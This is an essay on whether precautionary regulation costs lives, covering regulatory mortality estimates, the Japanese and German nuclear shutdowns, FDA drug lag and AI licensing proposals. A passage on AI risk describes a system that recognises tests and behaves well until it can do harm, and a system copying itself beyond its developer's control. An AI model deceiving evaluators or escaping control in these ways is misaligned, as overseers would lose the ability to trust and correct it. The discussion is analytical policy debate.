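Estimates of how much regulatory cost leads to one death differ by more than a factor of ten. Keeney (1990), in *Mortality Risks Induced by Economic Expenditures*, built the first formal model. He assumed that the known association between low income and early death was causal, and estimated one death for every $7.25 million in 1980 dollars. Lutter and Morrall (1994), in *Health-Health Analysis*, put the figure at $9 million to $12 million. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, estimate $75.4 million to $123.2 million in 2015 dollars, and their later update, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, gives $83.1 million to $133.8 million for 2019. A higher figure means that a given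 cost causes fewer deaths, so Broughel and Viscusi, though critics of regulation, attribute fewer deaths to the same cost than the earlier researchers did.

Broughel and Viscusi take their method from *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, a 1994 paper by Viscusi. It starts from the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. American transport officials put this value at $9.4 million in 2015. Broughel and Viscusi calculate that Americans spend about 8 to 12 cents less on health for each dollar of income they lose. Incomes therefore have to fall by a total of $75.4 million to $123.2 million before health spending falls by $9.4 million, which they treat as the loss of one life.

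As a hypothetical example, suppose a new safety rule for power plants costs $2 billion and saves 50 lives:

| Estimate (2015 dollars) | Cost that induces one death | Induced deaths | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest American estimate from income and death rates | $8 million | 250 | −200 |
| Highest American estimate from income and death rates | $26 million | 77 | −27 |
| Broughel and Viscusi, low | $75.4 million | 27 | 23 |
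| Broughel and Viscusi, high | $123.2 million | 16 | 34 |

Depending on the estimate used, the same rule causes 200 more deaths than it prevents or prevents 34 more than it causes. The result was clearer for a real proposal to ban oyster harvesting in the Gulf of Mexico. Kuchler and colleagues, whose 1999 study Broughel and Viscusi describe, estimated that the ban would prevent about 17 deaths a year from food poisoning and cause 8 to 12 by reducing fishermen's incomes. The ban would therefore save lives on net, even with one of the lower estimates of the cost per death.

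#### Whether income causes health

All these figures assume that losing income makes people die sooner. That assumption was disputed in 1992, when the White House budget office suspended its review of a workplace rule on air contaminants because its cost might lead to more deaths than the rule prevented. Congress's auditors replied that the office had mistaken a correlation for a cause. Illness also makes people poorer, and education may make people both richer and healthier. One research team found that most of the effect of income on health disappears once education is taken into account.

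Unexpected gains in income should give a cleaner test, but the results conflict. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winners were less likely to die, while a later one found no effect on adult mortality. An American law gave higher pensions to people born before 1917 than to those born just after, and the group with higher pensions had higher mortality. But mortality fell by 2% in American counties four or more years after a Native American casino opened, and cash payments improved the growth of poor children in a randomised trial in Mexico.

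Broughel and Viscusi reply that most studies that found no effect covered only a few years or only adults, while income may matter most in childhood. This is plausible, but it also means that many of the deaths would come decades after the rule, when nobody could trace them to it. Their own method has the same problem, because it assumes that an extra $9.4 million spent on health saves a life. In a large American experiment in the 1980s, people with more generous insurance spent considerably more on care but did not always become noticeably healthier. In a more recent experiment, which supports the assumption better, the American tax authority wrote to randomly selected people who had paid a penalty for being uninsured. More of them took up insurance, and deaths among the middle-aged fell.

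In *Federal Regulation and Mortality in the 50 States*, Broughel and Chambers (2021) conceded that researchers had yet to show how much the effect matters in practice, and tried to measure it. They found that a 1% increase in the federal regulation binding on a state raised its score on a mortality index by 0.53% to 1.35%. The index ranks states on deaths from twelve groups of chronic conditions, so a 1% higher score does not mean 1% more deaths. The death data also cover only four separate years between 1995 and 2014. A state's industries help determine how many federal rules bind it, and may also affect its residents' health in other ways.

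Martin Katzman, reviewing *Searching for Safety* for the Cato Institute's journal in 1988, was sympathetic but thought Wildavsky had shown only that wealth and health were linked on average. The link was less clear at the margin, since people in Utah lived much longer than people in richer Nevada. Wildavsky's own exception for the highest levels of wealth supports this doubt, because the United States was already one of the richest countries. The calculation is therefore useful mainly for rejecting rules that cost hundreds of millions of dollars for each life they save. Most disputed rules cost much less. Across nine recent American air pollution rules, the average cost was between $200,000 and $24 million per life saved, though each rule's effects were so uncertain that it might have saved nobody.

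### Japan: dearer electricity and cold homes

Reactor shutdowns provide better evidence that a precaution can kill, because researchers can trace the harm through a single price or kind of pollution. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's book, had already noted that blocking nuclear power leads people to burn more coal and wood. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, two countries shut down reactors, which tested this claim on a large scale.

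Before the Fukushima accident, nuclear power supplied nearly 30% of Japan's electricity. Operators then closed the surviving reactors one after another for routine inspections, and the authorities did not let them restart until they had met new safety standards, a policy close to strong precaution. No reactor ran in 2014. The utilities burned more imported fossil fuel instead, and in some regions the price of electricity rose by as much as 38%.

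Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied the consequences in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). Electricity prices rose by different amounts across Japan because some regions had depended on nuclear power much more than others. The economists confirmed that people used less electricity where it became more expensive. They then used deaths in 21 of Japan's largest cities to examine whether cold weather killed more people as prices rose. They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014, all associated with very cold weather, presumably because people heated their homes less to save money.

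Those cities held about 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the national figure would be about 4,600 deaths, or more than 1,100 a year. That excludes anyone killed by smoke from the extra fossil fuel. However, the government was also urging people to save electricity, which could have led them to turn down the heating regardless of price. The researchers had to separate the effect of price from everything else that changed in Japan after the disaster, and they can't be sure they fully succeeded.

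They compared their result with an estimate of 1,232 deaths caused by the evacuation around Fukushima, where radiation has killed few people, if any. This comparison does not show that the shutdown was a mistake, because closing the other reactors could not save anyone who had already died. The relevant comparison is with the number of people future accidents would have killed. Suppose that Japan, with all its reactors running, could expect one serious accident every 40 years, which is roughly its record up to 2011. At 1,100 deaths a year, the shutdown would save lives overall only if each accident killed more than about 44,000 people. Fukushima killed far fewer, though with a different wind and worse luck it might have forced people to leave Tokyo. Someone who took that possibility very seriously could still defend a pause for inspections, but leaving every reactor off for years would be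 harder to defend.

### Germany: coal smoke

Germany's decision was more deliberate. Within months of Fukushima it had permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors and passed a law to close the rest, and the last three shut in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2019) used hourly records from power plants to train a machine-learning model to predict how much each plant would generate under given conditions. They then simulated the same hours with the closed reactors still running, and found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the additional pollution caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year, as Broughel and Chambers report.

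The 2019 version put the total cost to society at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from air pollution deaths. The 2022 journal version lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion. Its authors still concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

These deaths are estimated rather than individually observed. The total depends on estimates of how plants would have run, where the smoke went, and how many people a given amount of it kills. The last of these uses the kind of evidence that Broughel and Viscusi question when American regulators use it to justify limits on fine particles. To be consistent, a critic of regulation must treat that evidence the same way whether a rule prevents the deaths or causes them. The simulation also assumes that Germany would have built the same amount of wind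 and solar power with or without the phase-out. If closing the reactors strengthened political support for renewables, the true toll is lower.

The accident risk on the other side of the tradeoff is very hard to estimate from first principles. In the 1970s the engineer Norman Rasmussen led an attempt to calculate the chance of a major reactor accident when none had yet happened. His method, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, was to work out the probability of each chain of failures that could end in disaster. By 2011 the risk could also be estimated from experience. Five reactor cores had melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 14,500 reactor-years of commercial operation, or about one for every 2,900 years that a reactor runs.

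At that rate, Germany's eight closed reactors would have had one meltdown in about 360 years. Over the same period, 1,100 pollution deaths a year would add up to about 400,000. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to the Chernobyl accident might eventually die of it. Other estimates are several times higher, and a meltdown also forces people from their homes and ruins land. But even if the estimate of pollution deaths were ten times too high, the phase-out would cause more deaths than it prevented, unless German reactors were far more dangerous than reactors worldwide have been.

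Hansen and Tickner's review, a chapter in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, found few false alarms. Neither shutdown would count as one in that review, because reactor accidents are a real danger. Critics of the German shutdown accuse the government of replacing a real risk with a larger one. Several of the coal plants were already built and their smoke was known to kill people, so better foresight would have prevented this mistake without trial and error.

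The two cases therefore support Wildavsky's claims that safety and harm are mixed together and that costs can kill. They provide much less evidence about his claim that people learn best from mistakes. Japan's experience offers some support for his views on resilience. He had advised countries not to depend on a single energy source, and Japan could lose all its reactors without lasting blackouts because it had enough other power plants.

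### Errors that people can survive and notice

Wildavsky always allowed for exceptions to trial and error. Before the dispute about Three Mile Island, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if a situation were so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". But they also warned that the number of possible disasters is potentially limitless, and that a society could exhaust itself preparing for ones that never come.

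In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky allowed for guarding against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and leaving the rest to resilience. He added that he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry. In *Searching for Safety*, he also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but maintained that resilience was usually better.

These concessions follow from his own theory. Trial and error works only if someone survives to learn from the error and enough remains intact for them to use the lesson. Short points out that failures also have to be fairly independent. A backup protects a plant only if it survives whatever disables the main system, and in a large, tightly connected system one failure can set off others. Short also worries that damage to the natural world might pass the point of recovery without any warning from earlier,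 smaller injuries.

Trial and error also requires people to notice the error. Asbestos is the standard example of an error that society survived but was very slow to act on. The first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) traces the warnings back to a British factory inspector in 1898, and Britain did not ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999. Governments took a century to correct the error, partly because the disease can take decades to appear, and a great many people died in the meantime. Wildavsky's theory works much better when the harm is immediate and obvious, as in a boiler explosion.

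Nuclear power mostly meets both conditions. A meltdown is hard to miss, and even after Chernobyl, people could study the accident and build safer reactors. People who disagree about AI often disagree about whether its failures will also be noticeable and survivable.

Defenders of rapid development, including Broughel and the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who have both applied Wildavsky's ideas to AI, can point to the failures seen so far. A chatbot gives false medical advice or a coding agent deletes a database, someone complains, and the developer corrects the next version. Many people use the same systems, so they find faults that no developer would have thought to test for. If more capable systems fail in similar but somewhat more serious ways, each generation of systems gives people practice for the next. Delay would leave them with less experience when a dangerous model arrived, perhaps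 from a developer that had not delayed.

Critics expect the pattern to end once AI systems become capable enough. A system that can recognise a test might behave well until it has a chance to do serious harm, so its developers would wrongly conclude from its good record that it was safe. A system that copied itself beyond its developer's control might be impossible to recall. And if an AI helped someone release an engineered disease, correcting the model afterwards would not stop the epidemic. Some of these critics would accept Wildavsky's argument for nearly every other technology but apply his exception to AI.

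The defenders' best reply is that each of these disasters would probably have smaller precursors. A model that deceives its developers is likely to do so clumsily at first, and people watching could catch it. This may be right, but it depends on someone watching, on developers being willing to stop when they see a warning, and on the lesson reaching everyone who needs it, which did not happen between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island.

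Wildavsky's preference for variety creates difficulties for both supporters and opponents of precautionary AI regulation. If a few models come to run a large share of the world's software, a single fault could appear across much of it at once. Wildavsky would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had become that dominant. But he also warned that expensive safety requirements drive out small producers, and a demanding licence for frontier AI could leave even fewer companies building it.

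## Drug approval in the United States: the invisible graveyard

American drug law is an example of strong precaution. A company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and effective. Critics have spent half a century estimating how many people died while waiting for that proof. Some supporters of licensing frontier AI want to copy the system.

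### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957, marketed as a sedative with unusually low toxicity, and companies eventually sold it in more than 40 countries. Many pregnant women took it, and thousands of babies were born with severe deformities. The United States largely avoided this harm. According to *Deadly Overcaution*, a 1990 article by Sam Kazman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had held up the application while she looked into reports that the drug damaged nerves. Thalidomide was still not on the American market in 1961, when news of the birth defects ended its sale around the world.

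Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments the following year. Under a 1938 law, the FDA had judged only a drug's safety, and a company could start selling unless the agency objected within 60 days. The amendments required companies to prove that a drug worked and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. They also gave the agency power over human trials.

Henninger, in *Drug Lag*, finds this ironic, because thalidomide's problem was safety and the existing safety rules had stopped it. But Kelsey was investigating a different side effect. Americans were protected partly by the delay itself, which lasted long enough for doctors abroad to discover what the drug did. That supports giving a regulator more time, but not requiring proof that drugs work.

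### The drug lag

The FDA's average review took seven months in 1962 and 30 months by 1967. Other countries did not slow down as much, and critics called the resulting gap the "drug lag". Kazman reports that drugs introduced in both Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1965 reached Americans an average of six months before they reached the British. Drugs introduced between 1966 and 1971 reached the British 15 months before they reached Americans.

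The pharmacologist William Wardell documented the lag in most detail. In *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, Wardell (1979) compared nine areas of medicine from 1962 to early 1979 and found that three to four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. The United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania, the 51st to approve the tuberculosis drug rifampin, and the 106th to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole.

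In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many drugs had never reached the market. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* reports that he used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would introduce each year. His main predictor was the size of the prescription drug market two years earlier, on the theory that good sales pay for research, which then took about two years to produce a drug. The model fitted the years before the amendments well. For the years after, it predicted 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced 16.

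A fall in new drugs would do no harm if the missing ones were ineffective. Peltzman tested this in several ways and found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen. The FDA said there were fewer new drugs because researchers had temporarily used up the scientific knowledge needed to develop them. Wardell called this preposterous. The FDA's explanation could account for companies everywhere producing fewer drugs, and a model with three variables can't rule it out, but it doesn't explain why British patients got the same drugs sooner than Americans.

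### Why a regulator might delay

Critics usually blame the delay on the fact that its victims are much harder to see than those of a bad drug, rather than on laziness. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug. Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, was ready to recommend approval after four months. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

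*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, which tells Miller's story, adds that a needless restriction is harder to correct than the approval of a harmful drug. A harmful drug leads to sick patients, lawsuits and a medical review, while a needless restriction produces no new evidence and so can last for years without anyone having to reconsider it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, likewise conclude that the FDA puts too much weight on the harm it might do by acting and too little on the harm it might do by failing to act.

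AIDS was an exception consistent with the theory, because patients knew which experimental drugs existed. They organised, and in October 1988 they demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters. The agency had already approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, after a review of only 107 days, and it later widened access to drugs still in trials. More recently, the FDA has sometimes faced pressure to approve drugs. *Rethinking Innovation at FDA* (Sachs, Price and Zettler, 2024) describes controversial approvals that the agency defended partly by arguing that they would encourage innovation, which is not one of the legal tests for approval.

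It is unclear who coined the phrase "invisible graveyard". The idea is older than the phrase. Kazman called the victims "invisible" in 1990, and in October 2010 the economist Walter Williams wrote a newspaper column called "Invisible Victims", which Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021) reprints in part. The economist Alex Tabarrok has done most to spread the phrase. In an August blog post, Tabarrok (2015) wrote that when the FDA fails to approve a good drug, the bodies "are buried in an invisible graveyard". By 2018 Williams was using the phrase as an established term.

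### Beta-blockers and the arithmetic of delay

The most famous example is beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce its workload. Trials in the 1970s suggested that they prevented deaths among people who had already had a heart attack. The FDA delayed their approval because it suspected that some caused tumours, and it required long animal studies first. Its commissioner, Donald Kennedy, said in 1978 that the delay had spared Americans a potentially dangerous exposure. Wardell replied that one beta-blocker, practolol, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it "optimally".

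People have repeated that estimate for years, usually without the word "optimally". The drug it concerned, practolol, had damaged the eyes, skin and abdominal lining of some patients in Britain, and its maker had already taken the tablets off general sale there. Wardell knew that the drug was toxic, but thought the harm was controllable and small compared with the lives it could save. He may have been right about heart attack patients, but the FDA had a real danger to consider.

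To turn such a figure into a death toll, critics multiply four things:

**deaths from delay = deaths per year × effectiveness × uptake × years of delay**

Deaths per year means deaths among patients who could have taken the drug. Effectiveness is the share of those deaths the drug would prevent, and uptake is the share of patients who would get it.

Estimates of deaths from delay can easily overstate a drug's effectiveness. Kazman's calculation for misoprostol, which prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers can cause, starts from an FDA estimate that such ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year. He multiplies this by the drug's reported 94% effectiveness and by the length of the review, nine and a half months, and gets 8,000 to 15,000 deaths. But the 94% was a reduction in ulcers, and the drug might do less to prevent the severe bleeding that kills people.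 Williams (2014), in *FDA errors leave many invisible victims*, blamed a four-year delay of the drug pirfenidone for 150,000 deaths from a lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Pirfenidone only slows the disease and does not cure it, but Williams seems to have counted everyone who died of it.

Kazman's figure for misoprostol also assumes that every patient at risk would take it. He admits that this may never happen, and that hardly anyone takes a drug in its first months on sale. But he points out that a slow start does not reduce the eventual toll, because approval nine and a half months earlier would have brought every later stage of the drug's spread forward by the same amount. The toll does depend on the level of use the drug finally reaches. If that level were 30%, his estimate would fall to between roughly 2,200 and 4,500 deaths.

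His calculation for streptokinase, which dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks, is sounder because trials had measured deaths directly. About 700,000 Americans a year reached hospital with a heart attack, and 9% of them died there. The drug reduced such deaths by 18%, so it would have prevented about 11,000 a year. The FDA took two years to approve it, so he attributes 22,000 deaths to the delay, though he still assumes that every patient could have had the drug.

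Critics disagree most about how long beta-blockers were delayed. Wardell multiplied his estimate of 10,000 deaths a year by three, because Sweden had approved another beta-blocker for heart attack patients three years before. Kazman describes a ten-year delay, from 1967 to 1976, which would imply 100,000 deaths at Wardell's rate. But clinical evidence that the drugs prevented second heart attacks dates only from about 1974, so doctors could not have used them optimally for that purpose before then. Others date the end of the delay to 1981, when the FDA approved timolol for heart attack patients and said it might save up to 17,000 lives a year. In a column for The Daily Signal, Williams turned this estimate into "as many as 100,000" deaths, which requires a delay of nearly six years at the highest rate.

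Because the factors multiply, several moderately generous choices produce a very generous total. In this hypothetical example, none of the individual figures is absurd:

| | Critic's figures | Defender's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year among suitable patients | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of those deaths the drug prevents | 25% | 20% |
| Share of patients who take it | 100% | 40% |
| Years of delay | 6 | 2 |
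| **Deaths from delay** | **90,000** | **6,400** |

The critic's estimate of the death toll is fourteen times the defender's, but even the lower estimate is a great many deaths. The formula also omits drugs that companies never developed because approval had become too expensive, and the risks people run while they wait. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) credits the economist Casey Mulligan with the point that people without a vaccine turn to substitutes, such as closing schools and cancelling medical appointments, which nobody has to test for safety.

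In 1985 Dale Gieringer tried to compare the casualties prevented by the FDA's extra caution with the deaths caused by its delays. He used drug disasters in countries with looser rules to estimate that the caution prevented about 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. He put the deaths from delay at 21,000 to 120,000 per decade. The upper figure has all the problems of the formula, but even the lower one is about twice his worst-case estimate of casualties prevented. Because he compared the FDA with foreign regulators that also required testing, his result supports a faster FDA much better than it supports having no FDA.

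### Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

The FDA could reduce deaths from delay by accepting weaker evidence, but it would then approve more ineffective drugs. The standard of evidence should depend on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2017), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the best standard for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States.

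Luck can make a useless drug look effective in a trial, and the conventional standard limits the chance of this to 2.5%. A looser limit lets more useless drugs through but rejects fewer good ones, or allows a smaller and faster trial. Isakov and colleagues used national data on the death and disability each disease causes to quantify the harm of approving a useless drug and of rejecting a good one, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

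An example shows why the best limit on a useless drug's chance of passing its trials depends on the disease. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which 50 work. With a 2.5% limit, about one useless drug passes and 15 good ones are missed. With a 25% limit, about 12 useless drugs pass and only two good ones are missed. For a deadly disease with no treatment, suppose missing a good drug does ten times as much harm as approving a useless one. If the less serious error counts as one unit of harm, the strict limit causes about 151 units and the loose one about 32. If the ratio is reversed for a milder disease, the strict limit causes about 27 units and the loose one about 127.

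The study's results follow this pattern. For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective therapy, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional limit. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the conventional limit was too lax. FEE, a free-market foundation, explains in an article on an earlier version of the study that only about 1% of patients with the most advanced pancreatic cancer survived five years, so they had little to lose by trying a drug that might not work.

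Under the looser standard, however, many more useless pancreatic cancer drugs would be on the market. Patients might take one of those instead of something better, and a company that had already won approval would have less reason to pay for a larger trial. A calculation that treats each approval separately can easily leave out these effects.

### What patients get for the wait

The strongest defence of the FDA is that its rules produce knowledge. If a company may sell a drug without showing that it works, a large trial can only cost it money, and doctors must rely on impressions, which can be badly wrong. Wardell complained in 1979 that the FDA had approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat in thirteen years, although irregular heartbeats often kill people with heart disease. Ten years later, a government-funded trial found that two newer drugs of this kind, both FDA-approved, raised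 the death rate among heart attack survivors. Doctors had expected the drugs to save lives because they steadied the heartbeat.

Later evidence also complicated one of Kazman's own cases. In 1987 an FDA committee declined to recommend TPA, a new clot-dissolving drug, because it wanted evidence that patients who took it lived longer. Government researchers had earlier stopped a trial because TPA seemed so much better than streptokinase that they thought withholding it was unethical. Kazman treats the committee's caution as a scandal, but he concedes in a note that a newer study had cast doubt on whether TPA was more effective than streptokinase.

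Critics answer that slower approval did not make American drugs noticeably safer. During the lag, regulators or companies withdrew about 3% of approved drugs for safety reasons in the United States, 3% in Spain and 4% in Britain. These rates are fair evidence against large benefits from the delay, but counting drugs rather than victims weakens that evidence. Thalidomide, for example, would add only one withdrawal to a country's total.

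Approval does not settle whether a drug is safe. Slate Star Codex discusses a study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved over about a decade. Only three left the market, but roughly 30% received new warnings or safety notices. Rushing approval seems to make safety problems more likely. *Agency Time Discretion and FDA Deadlines* (2012), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, found more of them among drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline.

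The drug lag has largely disappeared. It was already shrinking by the late 1990s, after Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* covered 241 drugs that American or European regulators approved between 2014 and 2018. Companies applied to the FDA first for 70% of them. The FDA's median review took 9.6 months, compared with 14.1 at the European Medicines Agency and 9.2 in Japan, and European approval typically came about five months after American approval. The American lead was smaller for the drugs that offered patients the most benefit. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, had reason to call the agency the world's gold standard in a 2017 article.

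So a regulator can become much faster and still require proof. But comparing countries can't reveal how many deaths result from the years of trials that every rich country requires, because some drugs are missing from all of them. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* puts the average inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug at $179 million in the 1970s and $2.56 billion by the early 2010s.

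### An FDA for AI

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to prove that a powerful AI system is safe before they release it. He debated the idea in late 2025 with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Shapira published the transcript in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Under Tegmark's proposal, the government would name the harms it will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. The company would then have to estimate the risk and convince independent experts that it was small enough. He compares this to requiring a nuclear plant's designers to show that a meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. He expects the requirement to make safety research profitable, since the first company to meet the standard could start selling before its competitors.

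Tegmark supports the analogy with the false claim that thalidomide deformed more than 100,000 American babies. The victims numbered in the thousands, and nearly all lived abroad. The true history would support his analogy better, because a regulator with the power to delay approval kept the drug off the American market.

Ball thinks the FDA shows how a regulator can lock in the assumptions of its time, though he does not want to abolish it. The agency built its trials around average results in large populations, and he argues that this works very badly for modern treatments tailored to one patient. AI would be harder still to test, since a general-purpose system has no single use. He also expects the list of forbidden harms to grow. If a model threatened people's jobs, those people would press the regulator to block it, even if it endangered no one's life. He would rely mainly on lawsuits,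 on standards that develop from experience, and on controls at physical bottlenecks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. He concedes that lawsuits can't deal with a disaster too costly for any company to pay for.

An enormous disagreement about the odds underlies this dispute. Tegmark thinks that without something like a licence, the chance of losing control of superintelligence is over 90%. Ball puts the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Even a 0.01% chance of human extinction would mean 800,000 expected deaths, so Ball's case can't rest on the low number alone. It depends more on his claim that licensing could make people less safe, for instance by concentrating advanced AI among a privileged few.

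In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that new AI models should perhaps be proven safe before release "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). The order that President Trump signed in June instead set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days and ruled out mandatory licensing. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that the government then in effect imposed licensing when it used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable, which forced the company to shut the model down for weeks. Londoño dislikes the FDA model but thinks this was worse, because the FDA at least works under a statute, gives reasons and allows appeals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) describes growing interest in a body like the one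 that oversees American stockbrokers. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton still prefers the FDA model and called for it in October, according to Shibu's *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026). He noted that drug companies spend about a billion dollars convincing the FDA, and said AI should face at least such a requirement (凤凰网, 2026).

The invisible graveyard calculation also applies to AI, and the result depends heavily on the length of the review. If a model would lead to treatments that saved 10,000 lives a year, delaying it for 30 days would lead to about 800 deaths, while delaying it for the eight or so years that drugs have often needed would lead to 80,000. But nobody knows how effective a general-purpose model will be or how widely it will be used, and estimates of deaths from delaying superintelligence rest on guesses about both.

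Other parts of the drug analogy carry over less well. The harms of a drug fall mostly on the people who take it, so AIDS patients could reasonably ask to run their own risks, and Kazman could propose letting doctors prescribe unapproved drugs with a clear warning label. A warning label on an AI model does not protect the victims if a customer uses the model to attack a hospital's computers or make a pathogen.

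Drug trials also give regulators usable probabilities. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a certain side effect, regulators can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. The same number of harmless tests on an AI model is much weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if users later connect it to tools that the testers never tried. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that cybersecurity is different, because a model either exploits a software flaw or it doesn't, and would make review mandatory there first. Without usable probabilities, Isakov and colleagues' method can't set a threshold for AI, but their reasoning still suggests a much stricter standard for a model that might cause a catastrophe than for one that might give bad advice.

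Finally, the FDA can withdraw a drug. Wardell relied on this when he proposed replacing the last and longest stage of trials with close monitoring after approval. The FDA had already done so in 1970 with L-Dopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, whose makers agreed to a follow-up of more than 1,000 patients that ended up lasting five years. An AI company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and the Fable episode showed that it can cut off customers faster than any drug recall could, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded or stolen.

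Approval before sale may also come too late for AI. An untested drug harms nobody while it is in storage, but AI companies use their models internally before release, including for research on the next model. The closer parallel for that stage is the 1962 law's requirement that companies get the FDA's permission before the first human trial.

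## Driverless cars and breast screening: benefits that AI can already deliver

The harm from delaying driverless cars, or software that reads breast scans, is easier to estimate than the harm from delaying a general-purpose model. The cars and the software already work, regulators control their use, and researchers have compared their results with what people achieve without them. If precaution about AI is causing deaths today, some of the evidence should come from these two technologies.

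### RAND's forecast of 2017

In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND Corporation report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves asked how safe driverless cars should be before people can buy them. More than 37,000 people had died on American roads in 2016. The report compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

In simplified form, the calculation for any one year is:

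**lives saved = deaths without driverless cars × their share of miles driven × reduction in deaths per mile**

At first, driverless cars save very few people. With 37,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of all miles would save 185 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of all miles would save about 26,600. So the case for introducing them early depends mostly on whether an early start makes that later stage arrive sooner.

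RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates this with two scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

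Waiting therefore leads to about 520,000 more deaths over 50 years, even though buyers take up the safer cars faster. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and in the long term in all of them.

That unanimity is less impressive than it sounds, because the user of the model supplies the assumptions. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, state that it does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. The most important assumption is that they improve mainly through use, since their software learns from the situations it meets on the road. The report conceded that waiting might cost few lives if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but considered this implausible. (Kalra's husband ran a driverless-vehicle company, Nuro. RAND disclosed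 this and said it had no influence on the work.)

In 2020 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix, though no driverless car went on sale to the public that year. Waymo then expanded the service city by city. From 2021 to 2024 its cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver, while people drove 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, or about 4,400 miles for each driverless one. Even at that small scale, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was already about 80% below the human rate.

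Waymo seems to have at least partly met the condition that RAND thought implausible. It got well past "slightly safer than people" with a small fleet in a few cities, helped by simulation and test drivers. This weakens the case for selling millions of driverless cars that are barely safer than people, and strengthens the case for expanding quickly once they are much safer. But Waymo needed public roads to learn on, so its experience doesn't support keeping driverless cars off them until someone proves the cars safe.

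### The crash data

Waymo's latest figures cover 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Waymo's cars also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three where human drivers would have had 58.

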